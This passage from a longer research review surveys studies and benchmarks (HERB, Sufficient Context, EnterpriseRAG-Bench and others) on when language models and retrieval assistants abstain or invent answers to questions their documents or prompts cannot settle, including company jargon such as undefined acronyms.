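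The instructions told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. On 284 such problems, they did so only 16.9% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) to 54.2% (Qwen3-14B) of the time. Otherwise, they either made up the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit, sometimes after writing that the problem seemed incomplete.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had noticed that information was missing by interrupting the models' reasoning at several points and asking for an answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would have reached its length limit, it answered "I don't know" at least once. The models could often also explain what was missing, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers asked them why the problem was unanswerable, which told them that it was.

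The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish answerable problems from unanswerable ones. By the end of the reasoning, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the gap by checking separately whether a model's reasoning identified the missing information and whether its final answer abstained. Their questions covered math, history, science and medical diagnosis. The table compares the unmodified models with two remedies.

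| Model and method | Reasoning identified the gap | Final answer abstained | Abstained once it had identified the gap | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unmodified | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 91.8% |
| With an instruction to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 89.1% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve training | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, unmodified | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
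| With an instruction to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 93.4% |

Even when the unmodified models had identified the gap, they failed to abstain about 60% of the time.

The easier remedy was to instruct the model to check whether it had all the necessary information and to say what was missing. This closed most of the gap, and an organization can add a similar instruction to a model it cannot retrain.

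The other remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to write down whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If it judges the question unanswerable, it must stop and abstain. The training rewards the model for following its own judgment as well as for getting the right result. This almost eliminated the gap, but the trained models also declined 7.6% (DeepSeek) and 5.3% (Qwen) of the answerable questions, which the unmodified models had always attempted.

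Qwen was barely better at identifying missing information after the training than with the instruction (72.9% against 72.8%). It still noticed nothing wrong with about 27% of the unanswerable questions, and a remedy that depends on the model noticing a problem can't help with those. An organization's private meanings for ordinary phrases would probably cause many such failures, since nothing about "active customer" looks incomplete.

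Liu and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't require retraining the model. Their program runs the probe while the model reasons. If the probe indicates that the question is unanswerable, the program inserts a reminder that information may be missing and that the model must not guess, then ends the reasoning early. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this raised abstention from 16.9% to 60.9% and lowered accuracy on answerable problems by only about one percentage point. Ending the reasoning early without the reminder raised made-up answers from 27.8% to 33.4%, so shortening the reasoning alone can increase guessing. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial model don't normally have.

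In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but then carried on. The researchers also compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, which is better evidence than comparing different model families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered. Training that penalized reasoning beyond the point where the model had settled whether information was missing raised abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

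All three studies used questions with a definite answer, such as a number or a diagnosis, so a model that ignored the gap usually had to make something up. But Opus could ignore it by proposing nothing. A test that checked only whether a model had held back might count "no leads" as a correct abstention.

### Falling back to a more general statement

Even without knowing what FZ meant, Opus could have told Kev something true about the email. People often say something more general when they are unsure of a detail. Someone who doesn't know that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in the state of Victoria may still be able to say he is Australian. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) names this move after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they have grounds for. When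 a speaker can't do both, a vaguer statement is a sensible compromise.

The study tested whether language models have what they would need to do the same. It used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because its training text is public. The researchers took facts such as a person's birthplace or the location of a company's headquarters, then replaced the real names with invented ones. In the samples they checked, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

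Srinivas and colleagues trained two sets of probes. The first distinguished real names from invented ones, and for models with more than 2 billion parameters it scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second predicted, just before the model completed a sentence, whether the completion would be specific ("Victoria") or general ("a region in Australia"). It also worked well, at least in the later layers of the two models they tested.

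The models overwhelmingly gave specific completions for real and invented names alike. Larger models assigned a higher probability to an incorrect specific completion than to a correct general one, while smaller models did the reverse. Adding more context about the person made the models favor specific completions more strongly, even when the name was invented. If assistants behave similarly, a long email thread around an unknown term could make a specific guess more likely.

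The researchers did not try to link the two kinds of information, so the study does not show whether a model would retreat if somebody did. Pythia models also have no training as assistants and only continue text. Most sentences that begin "Allan Peiper was born in" go on to name a place, so a preference for specific completions may partly reflect how people write. An assistant might do better, since Ferrando and colleagues found that the chat version of Gemma uses its recognition of names when it declines to answer.

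*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a procedure for making a finished answer less specific where the model is unsure. The model splits the answer into single claims and rates its confidence in each. For any claim below a chosen threshold, it writes progressively vaguer versions and keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold. An exact date of birth might become a year, for example. If no version meets the threshold, the model drops the claim.

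This balanced accuracy and detail better than deleting the doubtful claims did, across five models and two sets of factual writing tasks. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) reports that a model can be trained to do something similar, matching how specific its claims are to its confidence.

Falling back on a more general claim is harder with private terms. A question about someone's birthplace supplies a broader category, because everyone is born somewhere. Opus did not know what category FZ belonged to, so "FZ is some kind of document" would have been another guess. It could safely generalize only about the email. It could have told Kev that Kumar wanted something called an FZ, probably in connection with a purchase order, and had attached a contract, and Kev would have known what to do.

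The procedure from Goren and colleagues softens a claim only when the model has low confidence in it, so a word's private meaning may not trigger any softening. A model that is 95% confident that "Oracle" means the software company would leave that claim unchanged, even if the organization uses the name for something else.

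## The HERB benchmark of searching company files

An assistant that does not recognize "FZ" can search the company's files for it. The search may find a definition, but it may also return many messages that mention the term or the same customer without answering the user's question. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called HERB (Heterogeneous Enterprise RAG Benchmark), which researchers at the business software firm Salesforce released in June 2025. The test uses a simulated company to measure how well AI systems answer questions from such files and whether they notice when the answer isn't there.

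### A simulated software company

The company has 530 employees and 30 fictional products. Its files contain 39,190 items, of which 33,632 are Slack messages. The rest include 3,562 pull requests (proposed code changes), 575 shared links, 400 documents and 321 meeting transcripts.

Experts first drew up 41 question templates for HERB and worked out the steps a person would take to answer each one. GPT-4o then generated the messages and transcripts, following nine scripts for how software teams plan, build and support a product. One question asks for the employee IDs of everyone who wrote or reviewed the requirements document for a product called CRM Analytics. One employee drafts the document, another comments on Slack, and two more make suggestions in a meeting. The meeting transcript gives only names, so the system must look up the IDs in a separate record.

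Some of the difficulty comes from private terms. Products can change names during planning or development, and staff use only the new name afterwards. The product MonitorForce, for instance, has the old name "torProX" and the alias "torAIX". A system has to work out from the files that such names refer to the same product.

HERB has 815 answerable questions and 699 unanswerable ones. The researchers made each unanswerable question by applying a template to a product whose script didn't supply the evidence. For example, the CRM Analytics team never discusses competing products, so this request has no answer: "Find the demo URLs shared by team members for CRM Analytics's competitor products." A search may still return something that looks useful, because the simulated staff often share public blogs and demo videos that seem related to their product but aren't about it.

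### What happened when GPT-4o could search

Without retrieval, GPT-4o scored zero on questions about people, customers and artifacts (links and pull requests), because it had no access to details such as a fictional employee's ID. But it identified 88.7% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o hybrid retrieval, which combines keyword search with vector search (a search for passages with a similar meaning). GPT-4o now answered some of the people and artifact questions, but it recognized only 25.3% of the unanswerable ones. If it invented an answer each time it failed to recognize an unanswerable question, its invented answers rose from about 11 to about 75 per 100 such questions.

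| GPT-4o with | Average score on answerable questions (out of 100) | Invented answers per 100 unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 4.6 | 11 |
| Vector search | 16.8 | 71 |
| Hybrid retrieval | 20.6 | 75 |
| HippoRAG 2 (graph-based) | 17.2 | 48 |
| GraphRAG (graph-based) | 10.3 | 37 |

The 88.7% doesn't show good judgment, because GPT-4o probably declined most of the answerable questions too.

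Whether retrieval is worth having depends on how often people ask questions that the files can't answer. Suppose we ignore partial credit and treat HERB's average score as the percentage of questions answered correctly. Hybrid retrieval then adds about 16 right answers per 100 answerable questions and 63 invented answers per 100 unanswerable ones. If 10% of an office's questions are unanswerable, retrieval adds about 14 right answers and 6 invented ones per 100 questions. The two increases are equal when about 20% of questions are unanswerable. If an invented answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good (L = 3 in the earlier scoring rule), the added harm equals the added benefit when about 8% are unanswerable.

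This estimate makes retrieval look better than it is because it leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. But 46% of HERB's questions are unanswerable, probably far more than in a normal office.

Changing the retrieval method can also reduce invented answers without losing many correct ones. HippoRAG 2, which organizes the files as a network of linked facts, scored about the same as vector search on answerable questions but led to far fewer invented answers.

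### Search agents and reading every file

HERB also tested search agents, which choose their own searches, read the results and can search again. The agents could also look up employees, customers, pull requests and links in structured records. This raised GPT-4o's average score to 33.0, mostly because it could answer questions about customers, but it recognized only 23.0% of the unanswerable questions.

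Other models varied widely in how often they recognized unanswerable questions, even when their scores on answerable ones were similar. As search agents, o4-mini recognized 6.0% of the unanswerable questions and scored 28.5 on the answerable ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 63.7% and scored 25.4, and Llama 4 Maverick recognized 57.2% and scored 29.0. So answering more readily did little for o4-mini's score on answerable questions.

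The agents' setup may have made things worse. A second model checked each agent's reply, and if it found no satisfactory answer, the system fell back on hybrid retrieval. The system could therefore discard a correct report that the files didn't contain the answer, then try again with a method that, with GPT-4o, led to an invented answer three times out of four. When the researchers allowed up to 20 attempts instead of one, GPT-4o's average score rose from 33.0 to 37.3, but the share of unanswerable questions it recognized fell from 23.0% to 19.2%. A developer could avoid some of this by having the checker accept "I searched and it isn't there" as a valid answer.

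In another setup, Choubey and colleagues put all of one product's files into the prompt, so the model could, in principle, read everything and confirm that the answer was missing. For comparison, they had agents search the same files.

| Invented answers per 100 unanswerable questions | Agent searches the whole company | Agent searches one product's files | All of the product's files in the prompt |
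|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94 | 93 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 71 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 83 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66 | 64 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60 | 65 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59 | 68 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 | 47 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 43 | 39 |

Seven of the eight models invented fewer answers when given all the files than when they had to search them, though for some the difference was tiny. Having all the files helped Gemini much more on answerable questions, where it scored 76.6 on average, up from 41.9 when it searched. But incomplete searching can't be the whole problem, because even Gemini, the best of the eight when given all the files, still invented about 39 answers per 100 unanswerable questions.

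### Why related documents invite an answer

HERB shows that GPT-4o invented more answers when it could search, but it doesn't isolate the reason. A plausible explanation is that the search supplies material for an answer. For example, GPT-4o might find a demo video that a colleague shared about another product and offer that link, whereas without the files it would have had to make one up.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, tested a similar explanation using questions about drugs and diseases. A question might ask which disease lovastatin treats, with familial hyperlipidemia as the expected answer. Some of the pages the models read named the exact disease, some named only its broader family, hyperlipidemia, and some named neither. Pages in the last two groups lacked sufficient context, meaning enough information to give a definite answer.

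Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were much less likely to decline to answer when the page named the family. Qwen2.5 7B declined 55.3% of the time with these pages and 83.8% of the time with pages that named neither. Across the three models, the difference was 13.8 percentage points after adjustment for how they answered without any page. When they answered from a page that named only the family, they were wrong about half the time.

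The strongest evidence comes from 130 pages that named the exact disease. The researchers made two versions of each page, one that replaced the disease with its family and one that deleted every sentence mentioning it. The models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often when they saw the family name than when the sentences were deleted. Since the question and the rest of the page were the same, the partial answer must have caused the difference. Telling the models to decline when a page named only a broad category did not solve the problem.

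The models declined to answer 28.5 points more often when given pages that named neither the disease nor its family than when given no page at all. So retrieved text encourages guessing only when it seems relevant to the answer.

We can only infer that the same thing happened in HERB, because nobody has edited HERB's files in this way. Rayeed and colleagues also used small models and multiple-choice questions, while HERB's systems had to write their answers. But models did make similar errors on HERB. Even when the researchers gave them only the evidence needed for an answerable question, a common mistake was to list people who had merely discussed a product's previous release as having worked on it.

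Private terms could easily mislead a model in the same way. Messages that use "PSR" without defining it might still show that it is a weekly document about sales. A model could combine these clues, wrongly expand the term to "Periodic Sales Review" and cite real messages as support.

Evidence from public questions shows a similar but smaller effect. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They report that search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on the others from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, though one of them improved slightly.

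Xie and colleagues also found that models abstained more often when the retrieved text stated that the answer was unknown. Company files will seldom contain such statements, since people don't usually post a message to report that their team has never shared a competitor's demo.

Retrieval can also increase abstention. *Orbit AI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on a simulated workplace with 20 unanswerable questions. Llama 3.2, a small model, declined 10% of them without retrieval and 75% with it, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite declined all 20 either way. Llama's rate started too low to fall much, whereas GPT-4o's started at 88.7% in HERB. The workplace also had only three short documents, 16 tasks and 16 chat messages, so it contained few near misses that could mislead a model.

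### Limits of the HERB results

HERB uses a synthetic company and covers only software development. Real staff write vaguer and less complete messages than a language model does, which would probably make private terms harder to interpret. A hospital's files would contain different kinds of near miss, and Choubey and colleagues acknowledge that other fields would need their own experts to design the scripts.

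All 699 unanswerable questions come from the same 41 templates, so they are less varied than one would expect from their number. Some may also have answers by accident, because GPT-4o generated thousands of messages and could have mentioned, for example, a competitor's demo that the script didn't call for.

GPT-4o also helped grade the answers, including its own. It rated answers to content questions from 1 to 100. For the other types, it extracted names, IDs or links, which a program then compared with the correct ones. For each of two models, the researchers sampled 50 questions on which the model had scored zero, and found that the automatic grades agreed with human judgment. The sample didn't include unanswerable questions.

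HERB's most obvious limit is the age of the models it tested. GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were current when HERB appeared, but developers have since released several newer generations. The scores are therefore out of date, and the figure of 75 inventions per 100 doesn't describe today's assistants, though the trade-off HERB exposed is still worth testing.

### Newer benchmarks and newer models

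*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, May 2026) simulates a much larger company, with about 500,000 documents from nine sources, including Slack, email and support tickets. It has 500 questions in ten categories, one of which consists of 20 questions whose answers aren't in the documents. To write these, an AI agent read a group of related documents, worked out how they differed, and asked for something just outside what they covered. A system passes if it acknowledges that the information isn't available.

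GPT-5.4 passed all 20 with each of three search methods, far above GPT-4o's 25.3% with hybrid retrieval in HERB, though the two tests use different questions. Twenty is also a small sample, so a system that invented answers to 14% of such questions would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. The benchmark's correctness score doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals, so GPT-5.4 may have declined many questions whose answers were in the files. It got 68.8% of all questions right with keyword search, the best of the three methods by this measure.

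The documents in EnterpriseRAG-Bench deliberately include code names and internal acronyms. This may help explain why keyword search beat vector search, which led to only 51.4% correct answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models behind vector search were trained on little company vocabulary. A keyword search can find "PSR" by matching the letters, whatever they stand for. No category in the benchmark isolates private terms, so its results can't confirm this explanation.

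The benchmark's public ranking measures little about how often products invent answers. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a web page by Onyx, the company that created the test, ranks Onyx's own product first with an overall score of 72.4%. Only 4% of the questions have missing answers, so a product could invent an answer to every one of them and lose just four points.

*WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) includes no unanswerable questions, so an agent would lose no points for never saying that it doesn't know. The system generates simulated workplaces from a short document such as a company newsletter. The four workplaces released in September 2026 contain between 127 and 181 emails each, with 100 questions in total. Two search agents running on GPT-5.4 scored between 0.69 and 0.79 out of 1. The researchers say unanswerable questions would be a useful addition. They also left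 out company-specific jargon.

The best evidence on newer models comes from *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), released in October. The benchmark simulates a workplace with 7,140 messages, documents and images, and 87 of its 1,613 questions are unanswerable. The researchers created some of the unanswerable questions by changing one detail of an answerable question, so the files contain a close match. Each model received either the 10 or the 50 records that a search ranked highest.

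| Correct on unanswerable questions | With 10 records | With 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.4% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.9% | 71.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall accuracy of the ten models tested, but it still failed on more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions. GPT-5.4's perfect score on EnterpriseRAG-Bench therefore doesn't mean newer models have solved the problem. Some of these failures may not be made-up answers, since an automatic judge compared each reply with a reference answer and could have marked down a model that declined to answer for the wrong reason.

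More retrieval had no consistent effect on these questions. It helped four of the ten models and hurt six, even though it raised overall accuracy for all ten. The changes were also fairly small in absolute terms. GPT-5.6 Sol got six more questions right, and Gemini 3.8 Flash got eleven fewer. A company that lets its assistant read more documents can expect more right answers, but it can't predict from these results whether the assistant will invent more or fewer answers when the files don't contain one.

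## Judging whether the retrieved documents settle the question

An assistant would invent fewer answers if the system first checked whether the retrieved documents settle the question. The check has to work without an answer key, because a company that already had the answers wouldn't need to ask. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition that makes this check possible.

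### What counts as sufficient context

The retrieved text is sufficient if at least one answer to the question is plausible given what the text contains. It is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

A plausible answer only has to be the right type, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. It doesn't have to be true, so a document that gives the wrong birthplace still counts as sufficient. A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not assume any that are missing. For example, a document that gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't settle where Bob was born.

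Joren and colleagues add two rules for ambiguity. An ambiguous question has sufficient context if the text separates the possible readings and answers the question for each. In their example, the question is "What sport does Mia play?" and the text describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Ambiguous text must contain information that resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille does.

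Suppose a sales team uses PSR for its Pipeline Status Report and a factory at the same company uses it for a Plant Safety Review. Whether the retrieved files settle what PSR means then depends on both the files and the user's question.

| Retrieved text | "What does PSR stand for?" | "When is the PSR due?" |
|---|---|---|
| One file spells out "Pipeline Status Report (PSR)" | Sufficient | Insufficient |
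| One file says "finish the PSR by Friday" | Insufficient | Sufficient |
| Two files expand PSR differently, and each names its team | Sufficient, with two answers | Insufficient |
| Two files expand PSR differently, and neither names a team | Insufficient | Insufficient |

The file that uses the term without defining it is still enough to answer the question about the deadline, so an assistant doesn't always need a definition to be helpful. When each file names its team, judging the files "sufficient" doesn't justify picking one meaning. The assistant should give both meanings or ask which team the user is in, unless another detail, such as the user's department, shows which meaning applies, as the train did for Ali.

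In *LIT-RAGBench*, a benchmark from March 2026, many models relied on a single source when their documents contradicted each other, although Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every inconsistency. A developer can at least tell the model to report contradictions. The prompt in *MM-BizRAG* (2026), a system for answering questions from business documents, does this and also tells the model to reply "No answer found" when the sources lack the information.

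However, some conflicts are not visible in the text. *Reimagining Enterprise RAG for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes 18 software services that share a business vocabulary, but "offer" can mean different things in different services. Retrieving text about the wrong kind of offer "leaves no trace", because the passage looks relevant and does not show which meaning applies.

The definition also gives one verdict for the whole question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the documents only partly cover, where a model should answer some parts and abstain on others. For example, the documents could easily cover only one part of "What is the PSR, and who approves it?"

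### An automatic rater

Joren and colleagues used a language model to apply the definition. They prompted it to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any assumptions hidden in the main question, then answer each one and finish with a 1 for sufficient or a 0 for insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 cases when the prompt included one worked example, and on 87% without it.

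The cases were deliberately difficult, and the insufficient texts often named the person or thing in the question. But 115 is a small sample, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 87% to 96%. All the questions came from public datasets.

Private facts may be harder to judge. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, gave the same prompt to a much newer model, GPT-6 Luna. They paired sufficient and insufficient versions of the same example and measured how often the model rated the sufficient one higher, counting ties as half. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.784 across six datasets, where chance is 0.5. Its lowest score, 0.676, was on a set of invented news stories, which, like private facts, no model could have learned. This measure isn't comparable with the 93%, and it lowers the score of a model that answers only yes or no, because such a model often rates both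 versions the same.

Chen and colleagues also built a small scorer that runs on a company's own hardware. It combines three checks: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model classifies the passages, read together, as sufficient. The scorer achieved 0.837 on average and 0.773 on the invented news stories. The coverage check alone did slightly better on the news stories (0.799), because they still contained plausible-looking answers after the researchers removed the key fact. Four methods that used a generated answer to judge the evidence scored barely above chance on these stories.

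A better score doesn't guarantee a safe system. The researchers used their scorer to decide whether to pass questions on to 12 language models, each instructed to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. On average, the share of questions answered despite insufficient documents fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share answered when the documents were sufficient also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

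### Combining the verdict with the model's confidence

The simplest use of a rater is to abstain whenever it returns "insufficient". Joren and colleagues rejected this because models were often right anyway. Their selective method treats the verdict as one of two pieces of evidence:

1. The model answers the question and estimates how likely its answer is to be right. The researchers asked commercial models for their two likeliest answers, with a probability for each, and kept the likelier one. They had open models generate 20 answers and then judge several times whether each was correct.
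2. A cheaper rater, with 24 billion parameters, reads the retrieved text in chunks of up to 1,600 tokens. The verdict s is 1 if any chunk is sufficient and 0 otherwise.
3. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical formula, combines the confidence c with the verdict s to estimate the probability p that the answer is right:

   p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bc + ds))

The researchers set the weights a, b and d using questions whose answers they already know. The system answers if p is above a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains.

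Raising the threshold makes the system answer fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers are correct. If p is well calibrated, a company could set the threshold with the earlier rule, L / (1 + L).

With the verdict added, the share of given answers that were correct was 2 to 10% higher than with confidence alone. The improvement was largest for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts from two Wikipedia pages. On Musique, a harder set, the verdict's fitted weight for the same model was zero, so it had no effect.

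Splitting the text into chunks could hide conflicting expansions of an acronym. If one chunk has the sales team's expansion of PSR and another has the factory's, each looks sufficient when rated alone.

Joren and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, and changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. On Musique, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after training, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA. This is fairly weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, since the researchers used one small model and found the training unstable. It also doesn't apply to methods that reward abstention directly.

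### Right answers from insufficient documents

The models tested in *Sufficient Context* date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and HERB later found a similar kind of drop. But the leading models also correctly answered 35 to 62% of the questions for which the rater had marked the context insufficient.

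Joren and colleagues found several reasons why models sometimes answered correctly even when the retrieved text was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was right half the time. Sometimes the text supplied one fact and the model remembered the other, or the model guessed which reading of an ambiguous question was intended. In others, the model had learned the answer in training, or the rater was wrong. On the 52 cases that people had labeled insufficient, the models were right only 8 to 23% of the time. Those questions were chosen to depend on their documents, so they are a closer match for questions about private terms.

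Little of this benefit is likely to carry over to private facts. A model asked whether the PSR is due this week might guess correctly, but it can't remember a deadline it has never seen. It can still contribute public knowledge, for example by converting a deadline in the files from Denver time to London time.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test. It uses two versions of 1,200 questions and their supporting documents, one with real names and one with invented names. For instance, Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale. The facts connected in the same way in both versions, so any difference in scores had to come from what the models already knew about the names.

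Without documents, six models averaged about 20 points out of 100 on the real names and almost zero on the invented ones. A single search raised both scores but didn't close the gap, which widened by 4 points for GPT-5-mini. Letting the models alternate between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap. When the researchers supplied every document a question needed, the models did at least as well with the invented names as with the real ones.

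A model's memory mainly helps when the search has missed something, and it doesn't help with private facts. The search also found fewer of the needed documents when the names were invented. A company that adopts the selective method should therefore fit the weights on its own questions. Weights fitted on public questions would probably give too little importance to a verdict of "insufficient", because models could often answer those questions correctly without the documents.

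Company jargon may be harder than *SynthWorlds* suggests, because its invented names still show what kind of thing they refer to. "University of Metrovale" is obviously a university, whereas "FZ" could be almost anything.

### Documents that support the wrong answer

A check for sufficiency can't catch a document that answers the question wrongly. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured how much this matters with three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters). Each received a question with five passages and an instruction to abstain if they didn't contain enough information. In the "missing" condition, all five passages were related to the question but lacked the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one of the five was a genuine passage in which a program had replaced the answer with a false one. For example, the program changed the name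 in a passage about the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer.

The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing, but an average of 41.6% when a passage was misleading. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about sufficiency first reduced the average only slightly, from 41.6% to 37.8%. By Joren and colleagues' definition, the models judged sufficiency correctly, because the false passage contained a plausible answer.

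Setiawan's result for missing answers looks much better than that of Chen and colleagues, whose models answered between 40% and 99.3% of the insufficient cases despite a similar instruction. But Setiawan removed every passage with the answer, while many of Chen's cases kept part of the evidence and lacked one necessary fact. Setiawan's models also had to fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain", which may have helped. An instruction to abstain seems to work best when the documents are clearly unhelpful, but company searches often return documents that come closer to answering the question.

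A document that uses the acronym in a different sense would have much the same effect as the misleading passage. If someone in sales asks what PSR means and the search finds only the factory's "Plant Safety Review (PSR)", the text is fluent, relevant and apparently sufficient. It is also true, so checking it for errors wouldn't help. The system has to check whether the document applies to this user, using details such as which team wrote it and when.

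Setiawan also tested whether a model could catch misleading passages by comparing its answer from the passages with its answer from memory. If the two conflicted and the model was confident in the one from memory, the system abstained. This cut the answer rate in the misleading condition to 13.3%, but the system also abstained on about half of the questions the models had previously answered correctly from good passages.

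This check would be an especially bad choice for private terms. If a model's memory has PSR as "project status report" and the right file has "Pipeline Status Report", the system would detect a conflict and discard the correct definition. For an opaque term, the model may have no answer from memory, and then the check offers no protection. In a similar case in Setiawan's results, Phi-4-mini had no answer from memory for 95% of the HotpotQA questions, and the check lowered its misleading answers only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

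Checking passages against a trusted outside answer worked better than checking them against the model's memory. For Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset, Setiawan used a second model to look for contradictions between the passages and an answer. When that answer came from the model's memory, the system wrongly abstained on 30.5% of the questions it could answer from good passages. When it was the known correct answer, the rate fell to 1.1%, with about the same protection against misleading passages. A company doesn't have the correct answer to every question, but it could have an approved definition of PSR to check passages against.

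All this evidence comes from small models and edited public text. Larger models may be better at noticing a document that doesn't fit, especially if the question contains other details. Even the small models answered fewer misleading questions from HotpotQA than simpler misleading questions, possibly because the false name broke a connection with another fact.

### Searching too much

If one search doesn't settle a question, an assistant can search again. Xie and colleagues call it over-searching when a model keeps searching after its results have stopped improving. They let o4-mini search for up to 19 rounds. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven, while it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones.

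Over-searching also costs money. The researchers measured cost in tokens per correct response, counting a justified abstention as correct. They added the tokens the model wrote, a quarter of the tokens it read, and 500 for each search. Search roughly doubled this cost on average, from 382 to 765.

The models did worst on questions that left out something essential, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. They abstained or asked for clarification on only 27.7% of these without search and 22.0% with it. A question about "the PSR" has the same problem if the company has two PSRs, and more searching can't reveal which one the user means.

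Six models abstained on 16 to 20% of the unanswerable questions when all the relevant evidence from the search seemed to support an answer, and on 89 to 99% when it all indicated that the question had no answer. But only 13 to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that the question had no answer.

The researchers tried to correct the imbalance by adding ten documents per question stating that the answer was unavailable. Abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, possibly because the search ranked these documents too low. Changing the instructions worked better. Telling the models that abstaining was acceptable, showing them examples, or having them first judge whether the question was answerable raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points.

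### When the search tool reports that it found nothing

A search tool can report that it found no good match, but most return the closest passages however poor the match. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens when the tool reports a failure. They deleted the Wikipedia articles needed to answer 557 questions and had AI agents search what was left. The table shows how often, on average, three of the agents (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) abstained under each type of tool response.

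| What the tool returned | Abstained |
|---|---|
| The closest passages, as usual | 24.4% |
| The closest passages, with a warning that they may be irrelevant | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare code, "NULL_RESULT" | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation that the index may lack the information | 83.7% |
| The same, plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The warning had little effect because the agents still used the passages below it. Telling them in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence also did much less than a failure message, raising abstention only to 32.3%. The added advice mattered most for Haiku, which abstained on one of the two sets of questions 34.2% of the time with the explanation alone and 69.6% with the advice added.

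The message had little effect on other agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on 1.4% of the questions with ordinary results and 3.2% with the message. They answered from memory, without a supporting passage, and were right on 39% of the questions. The system prompt worked better but raised their abstention rate only to 17.3%.

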